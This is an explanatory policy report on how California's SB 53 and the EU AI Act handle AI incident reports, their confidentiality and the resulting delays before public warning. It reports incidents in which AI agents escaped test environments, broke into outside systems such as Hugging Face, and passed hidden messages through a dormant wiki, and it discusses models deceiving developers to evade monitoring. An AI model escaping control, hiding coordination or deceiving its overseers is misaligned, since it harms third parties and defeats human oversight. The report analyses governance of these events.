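# Confidentiality of AI incident reports and the gap between regulator knowledge and public warning

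## What an AI incident report is and how a warning can travel

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority that an artificial intelligence system caused harm, nearly did, or escaped its developer's control. Laws in California, the European Union and a few other jurisdictions require the companies that build the most capable AI models to file these reports, and restrict who else may read them. These companies know far more about their technology and its risks than governments do, and they may prefer not to disclose incidents. LawAI, a legal research institute, says mandatory reporting can narrow this gap in knowledge.

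AI incident reporting is still new. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws modeled on California's. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

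Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model, and its engineers find in the logs that, nine days earlier, the model entered the computers of a software supplier that had no part in the test. Local law makes the event reportable, so the company files a report. One office of one government now knows about the incident. Filing the report does not ensure that the supplier finds out, or that other companies training similar models do, though they may see the same behaviour the following month. That depends on what the authority does with the report and what the law allows it to do.

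### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legislators need a measurable definition, so they tend to rely on the amount of computation used to train the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and calls a company that trains a model above it a frontier developer.

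"Incident" is harder to define. Wei and Heim count any event that caused harm or could have, and they call the harmless ones near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm for an "incident" and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

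Whether a law's definition of an incident includes near misses matters because they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and another estimate that near misses can outnumber harm events by 300 to one. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, a law that counts only harm leaves out most of the evidence. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes some deceptive behaviour by a model before anyone is hurt.

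A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it. The incident may cause harm or be a near miss.

A regulator is a public authority with the power to supervise an industry and, usually, to punish. The office that receives incident reports does not have to be a regulator. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

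A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. A public-records law gives people a right to see government documents. California's requires agencies to make their records available for inspection unless an exemption applies, according to the summary attached to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 700* (2019).

### From detection to publication

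A warning begins when someone notices a problem. Developers monitor their models with automatic filters and classifiers that flag suspect behaviour for people to check, but these tools miss a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Signs of an incident are also spread across cloud hosts, partner firms and the companies that build products on a model, so no single firm sees them all. Models still in training or testing have few outside users who might complain. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of such models for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

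The developer then has to judge whether what it found meets the legal definition, usually alone and before any outsider knows about it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) borrows Gomez and colleagues' term "detection asymmetry" for the situation the EU's wording creates, in which the same company sees the safety problem and decides whether to escalate it.

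Loose definitions make it easier not to report an incident. Wei and Heim recount that after some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. An AI example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A Cal OES official told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local).

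A company that accepts that it must file has 15 days from discovery under SB 53, or 24 hours where people are in imminent danger, and 2 to 15 days under the AI Act. First reports tend to contain little detail because the investigation has barely begun. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

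Some companies will file late, say little, or not file at all. Wei and Heim note that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as their main reasons for not reporting, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the fear of exposing intellectual property. Reports don't have to come only from the developer, though, because the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page also takes confidential reports from members of the public.

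Someone at the authority must now read the report, decide how urgent it is and ask for any missing information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Trivial or false reports can make a real one harder to spot, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers will send them to distract regulators.

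To pass a report on, the authority needs legal permission and must know who should receive it. SB 53 permits the authority to share reports with other parts of government but does not require it to. Fragmented reporting can also hinder authorities that are willing to share. Wei and Heim point to American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates, which makes the data difficult to combine.

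Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. An authority might release the report itself, an edited version, an alert that describes the hazard without naming anyone, or a periodic summary. California's law provides for a yearly summary, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027.

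Secrecy is only one possible reason the public hears nothing about an incident. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would have changed if the authority had published every report on the day it arrived. If the authority had no report, because the developer missed the event or judged it to be below the threshold, publication would have changed nothing, and the failure is one of detection or reporting. The failure is one of confidentiality if the authority had a full report and the law kept it from people who could have used it. In a less clear case, the authority was free to share the report but did not, perhaps because it lacked staff. The test is imperfect because the two kinds of failure interact. A developer that expects outsiders to read its report may write a less detailed one, or none.

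### Five audiences

Police forces and cybersecurity agencies can act on an incident report using powers that the receiving office lacks. An authority abroad can compare the report with what the same developer filed there. Comparing files from several offices may reveal that an apparent accident is part of a pattern.

Affected organisations have the most urgent and the narrowest need for information. The supplier in the invented case needs to know when the model got in, which systems it reached and what it took or changed, so that it can change passwords, look for damage and tell its own customers. It needs these details within hours or days, but it does not need anyone to publish them.

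Other developers could test their own models for the same behaviour and adjust their monitoring. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that incident reports can surface harms which developers and regulators had not considered, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects a reporting system to help industry and regulators coordinate on fixes. Rivals need a technical account of what went wrong and have little use for the company's name. Wei and Heim distinguish between sharing information about security vulnerabilities, which carries risks, and sharing information about safety hazards, which is critical to learning. A report about a model that breaks into somebody else's computers would contain both kinds of information.

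Researchers want to know what caused an incident, but developers rarely share the material needed to find out. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools that an AI agent used among the material needed. They observe that public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. With that reasoning, a researcher could see, for instance, why an agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Unlike the supplier, researchers can often wait some months for information.

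The public can decide which products to trust and can press legislators and companies to act. People who have suffered something similar may recognise it and come forward. To do any of this, they need a public warning, a statement open to everyone that is specific and early enough to act on. Publication also reaches the other four audiences at once, including those that officials did not think to contact, but it reaches anyone who wants to repeat the attack as well.

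### Five restrictions

An exemption from records requests removes the citizen's right to demand the report. If the exemption allows the authority to withhold the report but doesn't require it to, the authority can still choose to publish it.

Trade-secret redaction removes passages from a document that is otherwise released. Training methods and details of how a monitoring system works are obvious candidates for removal, but they are also much of what another developer or a researcher would want to read.

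Professional secrecy, a concept of EU law, bars officials from disclosing confidential information they obtain in their work, whether or not anyone has asked for a document. The duty can therefore cover an informal telephone call to another company as well as a formal release.

Aggregation means that the authority combines several reports into a summary without the names of those who filed them. This works only if there are enough reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports, and acknowledges that this reduces detail. Because there are few frontier developers, if an authority receives three reports in a year and lists "one loss-of-control incident", that entry may identify the company. If the authority instead lists "three critical incidents", other developers learn almost nothing from the summary.

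A yearly summary delays warnings even if nothing is deleted from the reports. An incident that happens just after the cut-off is not published for twelve months, and the average delay is six months if incidents are spread evenly over the year.

In this field, "confidential" can describe either the identity of whoever files a report or the report's content. Wei and Heim use it for the identity of the person or company that files, which a reporting system may leave open, keep confidential or never collect. Records exemptions and professional secrecy can also keep the content from the public. In principle, an authority could withhold the name and publish the rest, but there are so few developers that the rest would often reveal the name.

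These restrictions on the authority don't stop the developer from warning whomever it likes. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators, rather than the state, made the details of the Hugging Face break-in public. But a developer has weak reasons to volunteer a warning. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) put it, the organisation that shares an incident bears the drawbacks, such as bad publicity, while everybody else gets the benefits.

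### Disclosure lag

Disclosure lag is the time between an incident, or its discovery, and the day a given audience learns of it. One incident therefore has several lags. In the invented case, suppose the model enters the supplier's systems on 2 March and the developer finds out on 11 March. The developer files its report on 26 March, the last permitted day. The authority finishes its review on 11 April and alerts a national cybersecurity agency, which warns the supplier a week later. Everyone else has to wait for the yearly summary.

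| Audience | Learns on | Days since incident | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving authority | 26 March | 24 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity agency | 11 April | 40 | 31 |
| Supplier | 18 April | 47 | 38 |
| Other developers, researchers, the public | 1 January | 305 | 296 |

Each lag since the incident is the sum of three waits, from incident to discovery, from discovery to filing, and from filing to the day the audience hears. For the public, these waits are 9, 15 and 281 days, so nearly all of the lag comes after the report has reached the authority, where rules on confidentiality and publication govern. For the supplier, they are 9, 15 and 23 days. If the authority had opened the report to everyone on arrival, the supplier would have learned of the incident 23 days sooner, but still 24 days after it happened. If the developer had called on 11 March, the supplier would have learned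 38 days sooner. The last row of the table also understates the public's lag, because on 1 January the public learns only that some developer had some incident. The lag for facts the public could act on has no end date.

Real lags are harder to measure. The European Commission's draft reporting template includes fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues note that it does not formally define them, so the "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The order in which audiences learn of an incident can also change. KQED reported that Hugging Face announced its own breach on 16 July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind it.

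## What California's law keeps secret and what it publishes

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Legislative Analyst's Office, *A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026). The law requires developers to publish their safety plans but lets them report incidents confidentially. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must post a framework on its website describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it would identify and respond to a critical safety incident. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to Cal OES, and the public has no right to read them.

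One of the California Legislature's findings at the start of the law calls for mandatory reporting to give both the government and the public "timely and accurate information". The finding on critical safety incidents mentions only the need to inform public authorities. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and its confidentiality rules fit that purpose fairly well. Legislators deciding whether to tighten the law can wait for a yearly summary, but a company whose computers a model has entered needs to know sooner.

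### What a developer has to report

A critical safety incident is any of four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
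- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one where a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

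In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out some odd limits on what the law covers. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, as does a risk of hundreds of deaths from separate events at different times. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to commit isn't covered at any scale.

In the invented case from the previous section, a model under test enters the computers of a software supplier. In California the developer would probably not have to report it. Nobody was hurt, nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, would apply only if the model had deceived its developer to defeat monitoring and had thereby shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into a third party's systems isn't enough on its own, which is consistent with what the Cal OES official told legislators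 about the Hugging Face break-in. CalMatters, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold so that the law covers incidents like the hackings of 2026.

SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of weights even if the only result is a loss of property. This definition helps decide which employees the law protects when they speak up, but it doesn't widen what the company must report.

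SB 53 requires developers to send ordinary incident reports to Cal OES within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must notify an authority suited to the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law does not require them to tell the people in danger.

The report can be very short. The statute requires the form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. It doesn't require the cause, the names of affected organisations or the remedy. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The statute doesn't require the date of discovery either, although the deadline runs from that date, so Cal OES would have to add a field to tell whether a report was late.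 If Cal OES posted a bare-minimum report online the day it arrived, the supplier might recognise itself, but another developer would rarely learn enough to test its own models for the same fault.

A large frontier developer that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. LawAI notes that even if a report worries Cal OES, the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

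Some incident reports may never reach California. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to the state's if it is about as strict or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rule instead. The designated rule need not require any report to California, so the state could fail to learn of incidents that its own law defines as critical. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

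Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it "may" choose whether to review those that members of the public submit through its portal. If an engineer at the supplier spotted the intruding model and filed a report, the office could legally leave it unread.

### Risk summaries from inside the company

Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as writing the company's software. They file these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries cover possible harms rather than incidents, but they could contain the earliest signs of trouble in models that no one outside the company has used.

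SB 53's strictest confidentiality rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to these reports to staff with a specific need to know. The wording is broad. An incident report has to state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so a cautious official could conclude that the rule also covers any incident report that says it was. Many of the incidents that alarmed legislators in 2026 began in developers' own test environments. If testing counts as internal use, which the statute doesn't settle, the reports most relevant to loss of control could be seen by the fewest officials.

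### The exemption from public-records requests

Subdivision (f) of section 22757.13, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces as codified, exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act:

- a report of a critical safety incident submitted to Cal OES;
- a report assessing catastrophic risk from internal use;
- a report from a covered employee, meaning someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

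The exemption for incident reports seems to cover reports from the public too, because developers and the public file through the same mechanism under the same section. Even if the supplier in the hypothetical case reported the break-in, it could not use a records request to see the developer's report on it.

This exemption is categorical, so it depends only on what kind of document someone has asked for. For records that no specific exemption covers, the Public Records Act has a general balancing test, which requires an agency to show that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding the record clearly outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Suppose a journalist asks in 2029 for a report on a 2026 incident, after the developer has fixed the fault and retired the model. Under the categorical exemption, Cal OES only has to answer that the document is a critical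 safety incident report. If the balancing test applied instead, Cal OES would have to explain why the report still needed protection, and it might have to release at least part of it.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any new limit on access to public records. SB 53's one-sentence justification is that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The risk to the response ends once the response is complete, and the danger to public safety will often fade once developers have fixed the weakness. But the exemption has no end date and no provision for releasing the harmless parts of a report. The justification does not mention trade secrets or the hope that confidentiality will make companies more candid, though the clauses on transmission and the yearly summary do mention trade secrets.

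Subdivision (f) does not name Cal OES's own analyses, its letters to developers or a tally of the reports it has received. On a literal reading, these fall under the Act's ordinary rules, though other exemptions might well apply, and the status of an analysis that quotes a report at length would be open to dispute. The 24-hour notice may also fall outside the exemption, which covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES. A developer may send an urgent notice to a police force instead, and the rules on police records would then determine who can see it.

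SB 53 doesn't explicitly require Cal OES to keep critical safety incident reports secret from everyone outside government, so an official could argue that the law allows a call to warn the supplier about the hazard. A lawyer for the developer could reply that the Legislature listed who may receive reports and that the supplier isn't on the list. The text supports either reading, and an emergency office with no experience of AI litigation may choose the legally safer one and not call.

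### Who may receive a report

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list of recipients does not include affected organisations, rival developers or researchers. It also excludes authorities in other states and countries, although New York and Illinois have similar laws and the European Commission's AI Office may hold a report from the same developer about the same model. The clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, so Cal OES has no express permission to send them even to the Governor.

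Before transmitting a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks related to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. They can still send the report afterward, but the clause lists only reasons for caution. Officials don't have to consider what a recipient could prevent by knowing, or how quickly the information would lose its value. Because withholding a report breaks no rule, an official can avoid the trouble a leak would cause by not sending it.

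The most likely official route for warning an affected organisation therefore runs through the federal government. Cal OES could send the report to a federal cybersecurity agency, which could use its own powers to warn the supplier. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to share the report or the agency to issue a warning, and it sets no deadline for either.

LawAI observes that SB 53 protects employees' disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The Attorney General will produce a separate yearly summary of covered employees' reports, also anonymized and aggregated.

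### The yearly summary and its delay

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Governor and the Legislature a yearly summary containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The statute does not expressly require the office to publish the summary, but it isn't among the exempt documents and is unlikely to stay secret once the Legislature has it. Until the first summary is due, SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to disclose even how many reports it has received. California's experts recommended changes to the law in November 2026, before that deadline.

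Cal OES must leave out from what it publishes anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and anything other laws prohibit it from disclosing. This is stricter than the rule for transmitting reports, which only requires officials to consider such risks. The stricter rule could remove much of the useful content. For example, a description of how a model got past its developer's monitoring would help other developers, but it might compromise the cybersecurity of the developer that filed the report.

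Suppose a developer discovered an incident on 2 January 2026 and reported it on 17 January, the last day of the 15 allowed. The first summary could then come 349 days after the report and 364 days after the discovery.

An incident can take more than a year to appear in a summary, because each summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one, and the law sets no deadline for the review. If a developer files a report on 20 December 2026 and Cal OES finishes its review on 5 January 2027, the incident can miss the first summary and appear in the next, 377 days after filing. A report from the public that Cal OES never reviews will not appear. Neither will an incident that a developer has reported only under an equivalent federal rule, unless Cal OES obtains a report of it another way and reviews it.

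### Why so few developers are hard to anonymize

LawAI found that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers covered by SB 53, and OpenAI was the only large one. Any figure about large frontier developers would therefore have been about OpenAI alone. A figure about all frontier developers would have revealed nearly as much to the two companies. If a summary had listed three incidents and xAI had reported one, xAI would have known that OpenAI reported two.

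The real number of frontier developers may have been higher even then, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish how much computation they used in training. The number has probably grown since, but it would have to grow a good deal before aggregation could conceal much.

SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or set a minimum group size. Offices that publish statistics about small populations often set their own minimum and publish a number only if it covers at least that many people or firms. Suppose the Legislature had widened the duty to report, Cal OES chose a minimum of three developers, and three developers filed nine reports in a year. The numbers below are invented.

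| Kind of incident | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | All reports | Printed in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model entered an outsider's computers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Withheld |
| Model deceived its developer's monitoring | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Withheld |
| Someone stole model weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Withheld |
| All kinds | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Each of the three kinds of incident involves only two developers, so Cal OES withholds the figures for each kind and publishes only the total. The Legislature learns that nine critical safety incidents occurred, but not that four of them were break-ins, the fact most likely to prompt it to act.

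More reports would not necessarily help. Suppose Developer C had also reported one break-in and Developer A one theft of weights. Those two rows would then cover three developers each, and Cal OES could publish counts of 5 and 3 with a new total of 11. But anyone could subtract those counts from the total and find that the withheld row contains 3 reports, so the office would have to withhold a second row to protect it. Even then, Developer B could subtract its own two reports from the total to find how many its rivals had filed together.

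Cal OES could use broader categories or combine several years, though combining years would delay warnings even further. A better option might be to describe causes and remedies instead of counting incidents. The statute's phrase "information about" incidents leaves room for a paragraph explaining, for example, that monitoring tools had missed messages between cooperating agents and that developers should check theirs. Such a paragraph would be more useful to another developer than any number in the table, and it would not need to name a company. Readers could still identify the source if the incident were distinctive, however, and some of the best-known incidents of 2026 were very distinctive. Where the press has already named the company, anonymity in the summary protects little, and a rule that still forces Cal OES to be vague makes the summary less useful with almost no benefit.

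### How the clauses changed during 2025

Legislators added several of these restrictions late in the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the draft of 8 July 2025, which would have informed the state of many more incidents and made one important kind of document public.

| Subject | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
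| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property rights | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test | Always reportable if it subverts controls or monitoring | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
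| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developer publishes them, with redactions | Developer sends summaries to Cal OES in confidence |

If the supplier had to pay to clean its systems, the July draft's loss-of-control category would arguably have made the break-in reportable as damage to property, but the category in the law as passed does not. The number of people who must be harmed for an event to count as a catastrophe also fell by half, but that change doesn't make the break-in reportable.

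The rules on internal-use assessments changed the most. The July version of the bill would have required large developers to post the assessments on their websites, on a schedule specified in days, and to explain any redactions. Readers would at least have known that an assessment existed and roughly what the company had removed. Under the final law, the public cannot request even the summaries of these assessments.

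The committee's amendments added the 24-hour rule for imminent threats and the yearly summary. Its version directed the Attorney General to publish an anonymized summary of all incident and whistleblower reports. The final text instead has Cal OES "produce" the incident summary and send it to the Legislature and the Governor, and the summary covers only incidents Cal OES has reviewed. Perhaps nobody intended the change from "publish" to "produce" to have consequences, but a duty to publish would have made it clear that the summary was meant for the public.

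CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows how the records exemption changed. One version exempted incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of the independent audits that were to begin in 2030. The next version removed the audits, so their summaries no longer needed an exemption. A later version made Cal OES, rather than the Attorney General, the recipient of incident reports and added the internal-use assessments to the exemption. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was describing a bill that had Cal OES as the recipient and the two deadlines that became law.

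The Legislature narrowed the duty to report and widened the exemption in the same few months. Restoring the July definitions would bring more reports to the state, but the exemption would still keep them from everyone else. The July rule on internal-use assessments, by contrast, would have given outsiders information directly, even if no incident had occurred.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, to propose changes. According to CalMatters, he asked them how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and gave them until 16 November.

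The governor released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's press release, lists wider incident reporting among the recommendations, along with state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order that a dangerous model be shut down. According to CalMatters, the recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

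Neither the press release nor CalMatters' account mentions publishing incident reports, narrowing the records exemption or warning affected organisations. The proposals they describe would give the state better information sooner, but would not change the clauses that determine whether this helps anyone else.

For the incident discovered on 2 January 2026, a 48-hour deadline would have required the report to reach Cal OES by 4 January instead of 17 January. The yearly summary would still have been due on 1 January 2027, 364 days after discovery, so only the state would have been sure to learn of the incident 13 days sooner. The earlier report could still matter a great deal to the supplier, which might also hear 13 days sooner if Cal OES chose to alert a federal agency at once. A new power to order a shutdown would let the state act on an early report itself as well as pass it on.

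A wider scope would also have mixed effects. Cal OES would receive reports about break-ins and near misses that developers can now lawfully keep to themselves, and officials could compare them for signs of a common cause. But if the Legislature left the exemption as it is, the public could not request the additional reports. The summary would cover more incidents from much the same handful of companies, so the problem of small numbers would remain.

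The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them. CalMatters reported that legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December 2026, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

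## What European Union law keeps secret and what it publishes

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves in place a public right to request incident reports, which SB 53 removes. Anyone living in the EU can ask the European Commission for a copy, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. But the Act does not require a yearly summary like California's, and the Commission could lawfully withhold much of a typical report.

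### Two duties to report

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers (developers that put their products on the market) of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the models that California calls frontier models, though the EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm alliance act legal, quotes the article as requiring providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate". Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

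Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or medical care. Providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority, a national body that checks product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. They must report as soon as they establish a likely causal link between the system and the harm, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and to disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

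Article 73 requires the national authority to notify the Commission of an incident immediately, whether or not the authority has acted itself. If the incident involved a breach of fundamental-rights law, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, and it has seven days to take appropriate measures. California's officials, by contrast, may share reports but don't have to. But Article 73 names only public bodies as recipients, and Article 55 contains no comparable duty to pass on reports about general-purpose models.

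Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce it only a year later. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some of them, to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same December date for the related duty of some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The delay seems to affect Article 73 indirectly, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. National authorities can therefore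 expect few reports before December 2027, and Article 55 is the duty that matters now for frontier developers.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 reports by 2 August 2025, and the Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system meant to let market surveillance authorities spot harmful patterns. Other rules determine what those authorities do with the warnings they receive.

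### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
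- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than California's in some respects. Serious damage to property can qualify without any injury, and an incident need not threaten more than 50 people. But it leaves out cases where the developer catches a model's deception before any harm occurs.

It is hard to tell whether the definition covers the software supplier in the invented case, whose computers a model entered during a test. Nobody died, and the supplier probably isn't critical infrastructure. If the model copied customers' personal data, a lawyer could argue that the developer or the supplier had infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but would have to say which. The supplier might spend a lot on cleaning its systems, but the Act does not define when such a loss becomes "serious harm to property". DLA Piper notes that many terms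 in the definition are undefined or vague, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have complained about this.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, and it is disputed whether this was a reportable incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's blog, doubts that it met the definition of a serious incident. Critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identified a breach of fundamental-rights law. He finds it a stretch to call a disused wiki full of agents' messages serious harm to property. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also notes that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. If they are right, a developer could lose control of many agents for weeks without having to report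 it to the AI Office, as long as the agents did little damage.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, says the law isn't clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty fairly narrowly. Press accounts conflict over whether the company filed a report about the wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed it did, while Euractiv lists the wiki among the incidents the company did not report. Outsiders can't determine which account is correct because the AI Office doesn't publish a list of the reports it has received.

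### Escapes before release

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. This exemption could matter more than the definition of harm for incidents that begin in a developer's own tests.

Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase fits a planned trial with real users better than a sealed test from which a model escapes, although the escape does put the model in contact with the real world.

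The official's reading is sensible. The exemption exists so that developers can experiment without a regulator supervising them, and that reason weakens once an experiment reaches somebody else's servers. But the reporting duty depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an escape doesn't obviously do that, since the developer has not offered the model to anyone.

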